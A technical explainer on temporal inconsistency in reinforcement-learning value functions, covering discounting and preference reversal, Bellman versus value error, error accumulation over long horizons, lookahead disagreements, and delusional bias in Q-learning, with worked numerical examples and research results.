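# Temporal inconsistency in learned reinforcement learning value functions

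## Value functions, discounting and what it means to choose consistently over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a pricing problem, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Many agents learn a value function, which estimates the reward the agent can expect from each situation onward. The estimate for one situation should be consistent with the estimate for the next, and both should be consistent with the rewards the agent then receives.

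A learned value function's estimates at different times often don't fit together, and "temporal inconsistency" is a loose name for several ways this can happen. The phrase has an older and stricter meaning in economics, where it describes someone who makes a plan and then abandons it despite learning nothing new. Showing that an agent with the first problem must also have the second requires an argument, which in turn requires some formal background.

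### States, returns and the Bellman equation

At each step the agent is in a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. The policy is stationary if the rule depends only on the current state and not on how much time has passed. The return at a given step is the sum of all rewards from then on, usually with later rewards weighted less. The standard weighting multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so a reward three steps away is multiplied by γ³.

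A value function gives the return an agent can expect under a given policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes prediction, which is working out V or Q for a fixed policy, from control, which is finding the policy with the highest expected return.

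Suppose an agent moves through three states, A, B and C, in that order, with γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0, and moving from B to C gives a reward of 2. Leaving C gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so V(C) = 10. From B the agent gets 2 now and 10 one step later, so V(B) = 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. From A it gets 0, then 2, then 10, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.9.

There is a shorter way to the last figure. The return from A is the reward on leaving A plus 0.9 times the return from B, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, without looking at C at all. This is the Bellman equation:

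V(s) = expected value of [reward + γ × V(next state)]

The Bellman equation holds for the true values of any policy because the return has the same nested form: it is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. That later return is already discounted relative to its own starting point, so multiplying it by γ discounts all of its rewards by one more step.

Now the agent may also stop in B and collect 8 instead of going on. Q(B, stop) = 8 and Q(B, go on) = 11, so the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state, goes on. The agent can make this choice by comparing the two numbers in B, without an explicit plan, because the 11 already includes the 10 at C.

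### How an agent learns the numbers

We can compute the values in the example by hand, but an agent usually doesn't know the rewards and transitions in advance and has to estimate the values from experience. One method waits until the episode ends, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and moves each estimate towards that observed total. The other method, bootstrapping, updates the estimate for a state without waiting for the episode to end, moving it towards the reward just received plus γ times the agent's own current estimate for the next state.

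Suppose all three estimates start at zero and each update sets an estimate equal to its target. On the first trip through the chain, A's target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, B's is 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, and C's is 10. On the second trip, A moves to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and B moves to 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. A reaches 9.9 only on the third trip, because the effect of the 10 moves back one state per trip.

After the second trip, the agent estimates the value of A at 1.8 and of B at 11, although A always leads to B and its value should be 0.9 times B's. This mismatch is normal, because bootstrapping uses the gap between an estimate and its target to determine which way to adjust the estimate. A learner that bootstraps will hold contradictory estimates as long as it has something left to learn.

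In a chain this small, the contradictions eventually disappear because the agent can keep a table with a separate entry for each state. Real problems have far too many states for that, so the agent has to use function approximation. It computes all the values from a shared set of parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, and an update to one state's value changes others as well. Sharing parameters lets the agent generalise to states it has never seen, but it can also make it impossible for the values to be consistent with each other. Suppose the approximator is so crude that it gives B and C the same value, w. The Bellman equation at C requires w = 10, while the equation at B requires w = 2 + 0.9w, which is true only when w = 20. No value of w satisfies both. If the agent visits the two states equally often, bootstrapped updates settle at about 10.9, while fitting the observed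 returns of 11 and 10 gives 10.5. Neural networks are much more flexible than this, but they have the same kind of difficulty, and Rawat lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case as one of the method's remaining weaknesses.

### The 10-or-15 choice

We multiply by the same discount factor γ at every step partly for convenience, since the Bellman equation depends on it. The other reason is how discounting affects preferences as time passes.

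Exponential discounting weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ. An agent with γ = 0.9 that can take 10 now or 15 one step later compares 10 with 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 and waits. Five steps before the choice, it compares 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90 with 15 × 0.9⁶ = 7.97 and plans to wait. Both values are smaller by the same factor, so the second is still 1.35 times the first. In general, an agent choosing between a reward x after a steps and a reward y after a + d steps compares xγᵃ with yγᵃ⁺ᵈ. Dividing both by γᵃ leaves x and yγᵈ, so the agent's preference does not depend on a.

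An agent can be short-sighted and still choose consistently over time. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 15 one step later. With γ = 0.6, it values the later reward at 9 and takes the 10, as it planned to at every earlier step. The two options tie at γ = 2/3.

Suppose the weights are instead 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of steps until the reward. This is the simplest case of hyperbolic discounting, in which each further step of delay matters less than the one before. Five steps before a choice between 10 immediately and 15 one step later, the agent compares 10/6 = 1.67 with 15/7 = 2.14 and plans to wait. At the choice, it compares 10 with 15/2 = 7.5 and takes the 10.

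| Steps before the choice | 10, weight 1/(1 + t) | 15, weight 1/(1 + t) | 10, γ = 0.9 | 15, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 5.90 | 7.97 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 8.10 | 10.94 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 12.15 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 10.00 | 13.50 |

The hyperbolic agent's preference reverses between the first row and the last, although the rewards do not change and the agent learns nothing new about them. The two options are tied one step before the choice.

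Many other pairs of rewards would produce the same reversal as 10 and 15. At the choice itself, one extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.5. Five steps earlier, the same extra step multiplies it by 6/7, or about 0.86. The preference therefore reverses for any pair in which the earlier reward divided by the later one lies between 0.5 and 0.86, and 10/15 is 0.67. Any weighting in which this factor varies with distance allows the same construction, which takes two distances where the factors differ and uses rewards whose ratio lies between them.

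*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, by the economist R. H. Strotz (1955), asks whether a consumer who picks the best plan today will still follow it later if free to reconsider, given that everything turns out as expected. The consumer has a fixed stock to spread over a period and weights the pleasure of each date by a function of its distance from the present. The best plan makes the weighted pleasure of one more unit equal at all dates, so its shape depends on the proportional rate at which the weights fall at each distance. When the consumer plans again later, every remaining date is closer, and one that was ten units away may now be four. The old plan is still the best one only if the weights fall at the same proportional rate at four as at ten. Since the same argument applies to any two distances, the rate has to be constant, and only the exponential function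 kᵗ has that property, which Strotz called the harmony case.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, extend the result to the discrete steps and uncertain environments of reinforcement learning. It is a corollary of their more general theory, in which the weights may change with the agent's age. They also give a human example of the reversal, in which many people would prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

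The theorem covers only weights that depend on delay alone. Strotz illustrates this restriction with the example of champagne on 26 September. If he looks forward to it because the day is close, its weight will change as the day approaches, but if he looks forward to it because the day is his birthday, the weight is tied to the date and doesn't change. Weights tied to calendar dates can follow almost any curve without producing a preference reversal. Reversals come from non-exponential curves that are measured from the agent's present.

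With hyperbolic weights, moving from four steps before the choice to five multiplies the value of the 10 by 5/6 and the value of the 15 by 6/7. No single γ produces both ratios, so an agent can't compute a plan's value by discounting the next step's value once, as the Bellman equation does. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) describes time inconsistency as a violation of Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that what remains of a best plan, at any point along it, is still the best plan from there. This makes it unclear how to train a hyperbolic agent with standard methods, but researchers have done so on Atari video games.

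### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

Even if we know that an agent's preference will reverse, what it will do still depends on how it expects itself to behave and on whether anything binds it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) describes the agent as a series of copies, one for each step. Each copy decides at its own step and then hands control to the next, for whom the present is a later moment.

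Suppose three agents are five steps away from the 10-or-15 choice, and all use weights 1/(1 + t). The naive agent plans to wait for the 15 and expects to do so, but when it arrives, the 15 is worth only 7.5 to it, so it takes the 10. The sophisticated agent also prefers the 15 from five steps away, but it correctly predicts that it will take the 10 on arrival, so it doesn't count on the 15. The precommitted agent is constrained to follow its first plan, so it collects the 15, even though it would prefer the 10 at the moment of choice.

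On this problem the naive and sophisticated agents take the same actions and get the same reward, but adding an earlier exit separates them. Suppose that five steps before the choice, the agent can take a side road to a reward of 11, which arrives when the 10 would have become available. The present value of the 11 is 11/6 = 1.83. The naive agent compares this with the 2.14 it expects from waiting, so it passes the side road and ends up with 10. The sophisticated agent compares it with the 1.67 it will actually get otherwise, so it takes the side road. The agents would also differ if, instead of the side road, they could give up some immediate reward to commit themselves to waiting. The sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.48, the difference between 2.14 and 1.67. The naive agent would give up nothing, since it believes it will wait anyway.

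The problem with the side road has the same structure as a case that Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, takes from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone would most like to try an addictive drug and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become an addict. Once they start, however, addiction will reverse their preference for stopping. The naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated chooser foresees that they wouldn't stop, so they never start. Lotito also discusses a resolute chooser, who starts and then stops out of loyalty to the original plan, without any outside constraint. It is disputed whether this is a coherent way to choose, but it leads to the same behaviour as precommitment.

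The AI literature has adopted these types more or less unchanged. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) takes the naive and sophisticated types from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In its example, a naive agent sets off for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a doughnut shop, without predicting that it will want to stop there once the shop is close. Naivety can also come in degrees. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) gives a procedure that turns a naive agent into a sophisticated one over a horizon of T periods in at most T − 1 rounds of training. It uses the number of rounds to measure how inconsistent the agent was initially.

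All three agents at the 10-or-15 choice have dynamically inconsistent preferences. Each prefers one plan now and a different continuation later, without learning anything new in between. Only the naive agent abandons a plan it expected to keep. Preferences can therefore reverse without an agent abandoning a plan, and it takes care to tell which of the two an experiment has detected.

### What can fail to fit

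In the earlier three-state chain, the estimates after the second trip were 1.8 for A and 11 for B, which are inconsistent with each other. The Bellman error measures this inconsistency as the gap between a state's estimate and the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. At A, that sum is 9.9, so the Bellman error is 9.9 − 1.8 = 8.1.

Value estimates can also differ from the true expected returns, and this gap is called the value error. Suppose an agent values A at 18, B at 20 and C at 20, when the true values are 9.9, 11 and 10. All three estimates are far too high, yet they satisfy the Bellman equation at A, since 0.9 × 20 = 18, and at B, since 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. The equation fails only at C.

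The third possibility is that a later choice doesn't fit an earlier plan. The 10-or-15 agent shows that this can happen without any mistaken estimate. It correctly predicts what it will receive and when, and its values of 1.67, 2.14, 10 and 7.5 are exactly what its weights assign to the rewards. Its ranking still changes, because it values the reward of 15 more highly in advance and the reward of 10 more highly once that reward is immediate.

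Errors in an agent's values do not necessarily make its choices inconsistent. The agent that values C at 20 still goes on at B, as it should. If it had valued C at 5, it would have valued going on at 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, stopped at B for the 8, and lost out. But an agent that forecasts at A that it will stop at B, and then does so, makes a mistake while following its plan. An agent that reaches C, finds 10 where it expected 20, and changes its behaviour next time is not inconsistent either. Strotz required that the original expectations come true, and Lotito likewise excludes changes of plan that come from new information or involuntary error.

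This complicates the central question of when value estimates that conflict with one another or with observed returns lead an agent to abandon its earlier plans. A value function doesn't explicitly contain a plan. If the agent's plan is the list of greedy actions in the states ahead, and the estimates stay fixed, then the agent takes the action it planned for B when it reaches B, however much the estimates conflict. The plan might break if the estimates change between planning and acting, in which case the question is whether the agent learned something. It might also break if the part of the agent that evaluates plans differs from the part that acts, or if delays are weighted from the agent's current time rather than from a fixed start, as in the 10-or-15 choice.

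## Value estimates that contradict the estimates one step later

Neural networks often still produce contradictory value estimates after long training. *Surprising Negative Results for Generative Adversarial Tree Search* (2018) gives an example from the Atari game Pong. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values by bootstrapping, trained for 20 million frames. In one position the network gave every action almost the same value, and the agent moved its paddle down. The move brought no reward and γ was 0.99, so the highest action value in the next position should have been close to the value of moving down, but it was very different. A few frames later the agent lost the point.

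Shared parameters and finite data both contribute to these contradictions. The Bellman equation averages over every outcome that can follow an action, but a dataset contains only some of them. The update for a recorded state also needs a value for the next state and action, a pair the agent may never have tried. In that case, the network estimates the value by generalising from its training data, and no observed reward corrects the estimate.

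### From Bellman error to value error

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that a small Bellman error often doesn't mean a small value error. This matters because an agent can often compute the mismatch between successive estimates from recorded experience, but it usually has no access to the true values.

Their argument starts from an identity. Write Δ(s, a) for the value error, the estimate minus the true value. Every estimate is then the true value plus Δ. Put these estimates into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and the result is the expected reward, plus γ times the expected true value of the next step, plus γ times the expected next Δ. The first two terms add up to the true value of (s, a), because true values satisfy the equation. Subtracting the whole right-hand side from the estimate leaves

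Bellman error(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ × expected Δ(next state, next action)

The Bellman error is a difference between the value errors at successive steps, so errors in the same direction largely cancel. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every estimate is too high by 100. The Bellman error is then 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. Suppose instead that each estimate is off by 1, independently and equally likely to be too high or too low. If each action leads to a single next state, the size of the Bellman error is 0.01 when two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they differ, for an average of 1. The two value functions have the same average Bellman error, although the first is a hundred times less accurate.

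The identity can also be solved for the value error, which equals the current Bellman error, plus γ times the expected Bellman error one step later, plus γ² times the expected Bellman error two steps later, and so on. If every Bellman error is 1 and γ = 0.99, the value error is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. At the other extreme, two states that lead to each other can have value errors of about +0.5 and −0.5. Each state's absolute Bellman error is then about 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5, or roughly 1. An average absolute Bellman error of 1 over the states the policy visits therefore allows an average absolute value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

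That range assumes that the average covers every relevant state and action. If some are missing from the data, the value error has no upper limit. Suppose one state leads to another, every reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.99, and the dataset contains only the step out of the first state. The true values are all 0. A network that assigns 99 to the first state and 100 to the second has a Bellman error of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 on the data, and so does one that assigns 99 million and 100 million. The Bellman error can also be large for a state whose value is correct. If a network assigns the correct value of 0 to the first state and −100 to the second, the Bellman error on the data is 99.

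### Ranking value functions on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues then checked whether ordinary algorithms produce such cases. They took a fixed expert policy for each of five simulated robots and trained networks to estimate its values. The simulator is deterministic, and so was the policy, so a single transition was enough to compute the Bellman error exactly. They compared three methods:

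- Bellman residual minimisation reduces the squared Bellman error directly. It adjusts both the current estimate and the next-step estimate in the target.
- Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the current estimate. Its target comes from a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshes at intervals.
- Monte Carlo estimation fits the observed returns and doesn't use the Bellman equation.

On a million transitions collected by the expert, residual minimisation generally had the lowest Bellman error, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then Monte Carlo. But residual minimisation typically had the highest value error.

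The contrast was sharper when a noisy version of the expert collected the data. In the table, a noise level of 0.5 means that half the actions were random and the other half had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 added. Bellman errors are mean squared values, and value errors are fractions of the policy's average true value.

| Robot and noise level | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
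|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Ant, none | 2.54 | 0.16 | 37.95 | 0.11 |
| Ant, 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

Residual minimisation had a smaller Bellman error with noisy data, but its value error was many times larger. The method can reduce the difference between consecutive estimates by changing the later one, and if the data don't include that next step, nothing corrects the changed estimate. Fitted Q-evaluation can't change its target in this way. It depends on the network generalising tolerably well to actions missing from the data, which it mostly did on these tasks.

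Missing data can't be the whole explanation, however. In another test, the networks trained on a single expert trajectory of 1,000 steps that contained every relevant transition. On HalfCheetah, residual minimisation had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.39, in raw units. Monte Carlo had a Bellman error of 2.76 and a value error of 2.75. Across the five robots and three methods, the ratio of value error to Bellman error ran from 0.72 to 77, most of the range the theory allows.

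The Bellman error was more useful for comparing networks trained by the same method. Among networks trained by residual minimisation, its correlation with value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 on the expert's own data, but negative for all five robots on data with a noise level of 0.1.

### Can a low Bellman error still pick a good policy?

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, defended the Bellman error as a way to choose which of many trained Q-functions has the best greedy policy. They argued that earlier attempts had often measured it badly. In a random environment, the target computed from a single transition is noisy, so the average squared gap between the Q-value and that target is the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. Their method trains a separate network to predict the average target and measures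 the gap between the Q-value and that prediction.

They tested this on four Atari games with 100 candidate Q-functions per dataset, and scored each method's top five on a scale from the worst possible five (0%) to the best (100%). Across the games, their method scored 65% to 95%, the raw gap scored 47% to 87%, and fitted Q-evaluation, which did best on Pong, scored 34% to 98%.

Their guarantee needs data that cover all states and actions, and at least one candidate with a low Bellman error. Among the high-error candidates in a four-state test problem, the one with the lowest Bellman error had a return of only 0.185, while the best had a return of 0.953. The guarantee is compatible with the result of Fujimoto and colleagues because their noisy datasets lacked relevant actions. With full coverage, a Bellman error near zero implies accurate values, but Bellman error is a less reliable guide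 with the moderate errors and partial data that are common in practice.

Direct minimisation is still a minority method. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, describe it as often less efficient but more stable with function approximation. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) applies a version of it to whole trajectories from language models. In this setting each action extends the text, so transitions are deterministic and the variance problem does not arise.

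### Small errors over long horizons

More recent work mostly studies how one-step errors add up in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) consider a chain of H steps without discounting, where the value error at the start is exactly the sum of the one-step errors. This sum grows with the square root of H if the errors have random signs and are largely unrelated, and with H if they all have the same sign. With errors of 0.1 over 4,096 steps, the total is about 6.4 if the signs are random and 410 if they are all the same. Discounting stops the growth after roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Training loss measures only the individual errors, so it can be small in both cases.

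In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) compared two DQNs on an artificial task called combination-lock. One bootstraps after every step, and the other adds up 64 recorded rewards before bootstrapping. The task's states form a line, and in each state one action moves the agent forward while the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. The two DQNs had similar errors against their training targets, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, which increased with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

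Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a modified version of the task. As the chain grew from 512 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's value error rose about a thousandfold. The chain was only eight times longer, so the one-step errors must also have become larger or more alike in sign. Each run had a million updates, so the longer chains may have been further from convergence.

Accumulated error is especially harmful in this task because it tends to be largest at the start, where the two actions are closest in value. With 4,096 states, the correct action in the first state is worth −4,096 and the wrong one −4,097, since a mistake there adds only one step. A mistake near the goal adds thousands. If the errors for the two actions in the first state differ by more than 1 in the wrong direction, the agent never leaves that state.

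More data doesn't necessarily help. Park and colleagues gave four standard offline methods up to a billion transitions on difficult simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount, and none of the methods solved all four tasks. Results on many of the tasks improved when the methods bootstrapped less often. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) bounds the accumulated error of a related method, which treats h consecutive actions as one decision. The bound scales with 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 and h = 8 is about 13 instead of 100.

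Adding up recorded rewards can undervalue a good action, because the sum includes the results of any bad actions that followed it in the data, even ones the agent would never take. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps one-step bootstrapping and adds penalties for contradictions across longer gaps. For example, if the recorded rewards plus a later estimate exceed an earlier estimate, the penalty pushes the earlier one up. Xu and colleagues' method extends a target through a recorded action only if the agent values that action at least as highly as the best of several sampled alternatives. On six groups of robot tasks, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 62% for the penalties and 49% for targets that always covered eight steps. 77% of its targets still covered only one step, so most of the benefit came from choosing which targets to extend.

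### Acting directly and looking one step ahead

Adding 100 to every Q-value makes the value function very inaccurate but doesn't change any greedy action, because an agent that acts directly on its Q-values uses only their ranking within each state.

Conversely, small errors can change which action the agent picks. Suppose the agent estimates Q(s, a) = 10 and Q(s, b) = 9 in state s. Neither action brings an immediate reward, γ is 0.9, and under the same value function the state after a is worth 9 and the state after b is worth 11. An agent that acts directly on its Q-values picks a. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 with 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 and picks b. The Bellman errors are only 1.9 for a and −0.9 for b, but because they have opposite signs, their combined effect of 2.8 exceeds the original margin of 1 between the actions.

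If some actions end the episode, lookahead can make even a uniform offset in the value estimates change the agent's choice. In the earlier three-state chain, suppose that stopping at B gives a reward of 12 and going on is worth 11. With 100 added to every estimate, the values become 112 and 111, so an agent that compares them directly still stops. A one-step lookahead uses the exact reward of 12 for stopping but computes 2 + 0.9 × 110 = 101 for going on, so the agent goes on.

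Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, measured how often a trained agent chooses the same action as its own one-step lookahead. They used agents trained with Rainbow, an improved DQN, and computed the lookahead with an exact copy of the game. The two choices matched in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite.

Looking ahead often lowered the score, sometimes to the level of random play. In one Breakout position the ball was falling, and the agent's Q-values correctly ranked moving left first. But the state after moving left had the lowest estimated value of the four next states, so the lookahead moved right. The trained agent had rarely moved right in such positions, and its estimates for the resulting states were too high. A search that takes the maximum over many estimates tends to select overestimates. In Pong, by contrast, one step of lookahead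 would have shown that the chosen move was bad, so we can't determine from a disagreement alone which estimate to trust. Hallak and colleagues reduced the values of unfamiliar branches by a penalty calculated from their Bellman errors, and in several games this more than doubled the original agent's score.

These disagreements are between two policies, each of which can be stationary. They become a dynamic inconsistency if the agent plans with one policy and acts with the other. One step before s, an agent using lookahead plans to take b. If it acts directly on its Q-values when it reaches s, it takes a instead, although its estimates haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened.

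An agent that always searches to the same depth can do this too. Suppose it searches two steps ahead and the step into s brings no reward. From the state before s, it compares 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 with 0.81 × 11 = 8.91 and plans to take b. At s, its search reaches one state further. If that state has a value of 14 on a's branch and 10 on b's, again with no rewards on the way, the agent compares 0.81 × 14 = 11.34 with 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and takes a. The values 14 and 10 were already in its value function when it planned to take b, but its search had not reached those states.

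If the values satisfied the Bellman equation for the greedy policy everywhere, every search depth would rank the actions the same way and the agent would keep to its plan. The reversal therefore comes from the mismatch between estimates. Unlike a hyperbolic agent's reversal, it need not favour the earlier reward.

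## Q-learning that counts on actions it will never take

Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. It therefore assumes, separately for each next state, that the agent will take the action that currently looks best there. This is harmless when the values are stored in a table, because the agent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. But if states share parameters, there may be no parameter setting that makes all the assumed actions greedy at once. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier showed in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018) that an action's value can then depend on a later action that the agent can't combine with that action, which they called delusional bias.

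### A policy that two parameters can't represent

The example has four states in a row and no discounting (γ = 1). The agent starts in state 1 and in each state can go on or stop. Going on leads to the next state with no reward, except in state 4, where it gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Stopping ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4 instead of ending the episode. The best policy is to go on in every state, for a return of 2.

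The agent computes all eight Q-values from two parameters, x and y:

| State | Value of stopping | Value of going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | 0.8x |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8x |
| 3 | 0 | −x |
| 4 | y | −x |

The greedy policy goes on in state 2 only if x is positive, and in state 3 only if x is negative. No greedy policy does both, so the agent can't walk to state 4 and can only get there by chance after stopping in state 1. The best policy it can represent stops in state 1 and goes on in state 4, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Setting x = −2 and y = 0.5 produces this policy and gives the correct value to every action it takes.

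### Two updates that undo each other

Q-learning doesn't find this policy. If the agent explores by taking each action half the time, the parameters settle at about x = −0.235 and y = 0.279. In state 4, stopping has a value of 0.279 and going on 0.235, so the greedy policy stops there and forgoes the 2. Its return from the start is only 0.3.

The updates for going on in states 2 and 3 conflict. In state 3, going on has the higher value, 0.235, which becomes the target for going on in state 2. The estimate in state 2 is 0.8 × (−0.235) = −0.188, so the update raises x. Raising x lowers the value of going on in state 3, which is −x. The update for state 3 has a target of 0.279, the highest value in state 4, so it lowers x again. If x rose enough to make going on greedy in state 2, going on would no longer be greedy in state 3, and the target for state 2 would no longer be justified.

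The conflict also affects state 4, where the value of going on is −x too. The reward of 2 pulls x towards −2, while the updates in states 1 and 2 pull it up, and x settles just short of the point where going on beats stopping. Lu and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the target for going on in state 2 to 0, the value of stopping in state 3. If the parameters make an agent go on in state 2, they also make it stop in state 3. With this change, the parameters settled at about x = −0.308 and y = 0.282, which gives the policy worth 0.5. The value of going on in state 4 was still far below 2, so the change corrected the ranking of the two actions without making the estimates accurate.

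The agent fails more severely if it trains on state 4 first, then on 3, 2 and 1, fitting each state exactly. In state 4 it learns x = −2 and y = 0. The target for going on in state 3 is then 2, which the estimate already matches. The target in state 2 is also 2, so 0.8x must equal 2 and x becomes 2.5. With this x, going on in state 1 also has a value of 2, which matches its target, while stopping there gets 0.3. The agent now expects the full return of 2 and goes on in states 1 and 2. But going on in state 3 has a value of −2.5, so the agent stops there and gets nothing.

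### Recording what each value assumes

To remove the bias, Lu and colleagues store several values for each action, each with the set of parameters consistent with it. An update passes back all of these values instead of only the highest, and discards any that depend on an impossible combination of choices.

In the example, state 3 passes back a value of 2, which assumes that the agent goes on in states 3 and 4. The agent cannot also go on in state 2 under this assumption, so the method deletes the 2 and keeps a value of 0. In state 1, going on is then worth 0, while stopping is worth 0.3 if the agent also stops in state 4 and 0.5 if it goes on there. The method picks the 0.5 and finds parameters that fit its assumptions, such as x = −2 and y = 0.5.

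When the method stores these values in a table, it provably converges to the best policy the function class can represent. Lu and colleagues tested it on small grids, using linear functions of four or five random features. Standard methods produced policies with a value of zero in 19 of 20 trials, while theirs came close to the best policy of any kind.

The amount of computation depends on how many combinations of choices the class can represent. For a linear function with d features and a fixed number of actions, the upper bound on this number grows as the number of states to the power d. With ten features, doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by about a thousand. The method also has to check whether any parameters produce a given combination. This is easy for linear functions but NP-hard for neural networks, so no efficient general procedure is known.

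Lu and colleagues also blamed delusional bias for what they called the discounting paradox, in which an agent trained with γ = 0 collects more total reward than one trained with γ = 1. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions twice, but its function class only allows it to make the same choice both times. Taking the first action twice returns 1.9, taking the second twice returns 2, and switching from the first to the second returns 2.1. The agent trained with γ = 1 settled on taking the first action twice, supposedly because its value estimates assumed it would switch to the second.

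In the reviews that NIPS published of *Non-delusional Q-learning and value-iteration* (2018), one reviewer initially saw no direct link to delusional bias. Lu and colleagues' reported parameters support this doubt. With them, the target for the first action depends on the agent repeating that action, which it does. The first action looks better because of an ordinary approximation error. The function gives the state after the second action a value of about 0.39, when its true value is 1.

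### ConQUR on Atari games

*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) gives up the guarantee so that the method can work with neural networks. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the network gives another action a higher value than the one assumed in computing a target. In the four-state example, a target may have been computed by assuming that the agent goes on in state 3. If the updated values there are −2.5 for going on and 0 for stopping, the penalty is 2.5 times an adjustable weight. If going on still has the highest value, there is no penalty.

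The penalty can also lock in assumptions from early in training, when the value estimates are still poor. ConQUR therefore trains several Q-functions in parallel, each with its own record of assumed actions. At intervals it makes several copies of the most promising ones and samples different assumed actions for each copy, favouring actions with high values. It then continues with the copies with the lowest combined Bellman error and penalty.

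Su and colleagues first tested the penalty without the search on 19 Atari games. They added it to DQN and to double DQN, which uses separate networks to choose and evaluate the next action and so reduces overestimation from noisy values. With the same weight in every game, the penalty improved DQN in 11 games and double DQN in 11. When they chose the best of five weights for each game, it improved DQN in 16 and double DQN in 17, but picking the best of five results favours the penalty.

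They then ran the full method on 59 games. They started from trained DQNs, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that one on 4 million frames. Scores rose by an average of 189% over the original networks, though a few very large gains contributed to that average, including a 35-fold increase in Venture.

A fairer comparison is with 16 ordinary DQNs that started from the same network and received the same extra training. ConQUR's average advantage over this baseline was 24.5%, so much of the 189% came from extra training and from having 16 attempts. ConQUR scored at least 10% higher than the baseline in 16 games and more than 1% lower in 8.

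Su and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence of delusional bias in the original DQNs. The evidence is indirect because the search also makes the candidates more varied than the baseline's, and a penalty can help by stabilising training in other ways. Retraining only the last layer also limits the function class to linear combinations of fixed features, so we can't infer from the result how large the bias is when the whole network can adapt.

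### How much capacity is enough?

Lu and colleagues argue that more expressive approximators don't resolve the problem, because for any class of fixed, finite capacity, there is some problem where it can't make a certain set of choices together. But for a given problem with finitely many states, a class that can represent every policy can make any combination of choices, so delusional bias disappears. The practical question is whether ordinary networks are large enough for the tasks they train on.

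Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) provide the closest evidence in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*. On eight small problems with known optimal values, they compared the Q-function a network learned by bootstrapping with the best approximation the same network could represent. The gap was often significant for small networks, but function approximation was not a major problem for large ones. The gap includes every error that bootstrapping adds, so delusional bias can account for only part of it.

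In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) trained DQNs on three small problems where the agent chooses between a left and a right path. Agents with four hidden units learned good policies on all three, but with two hidden units, most runs on the hardest problem converged to the worse path.
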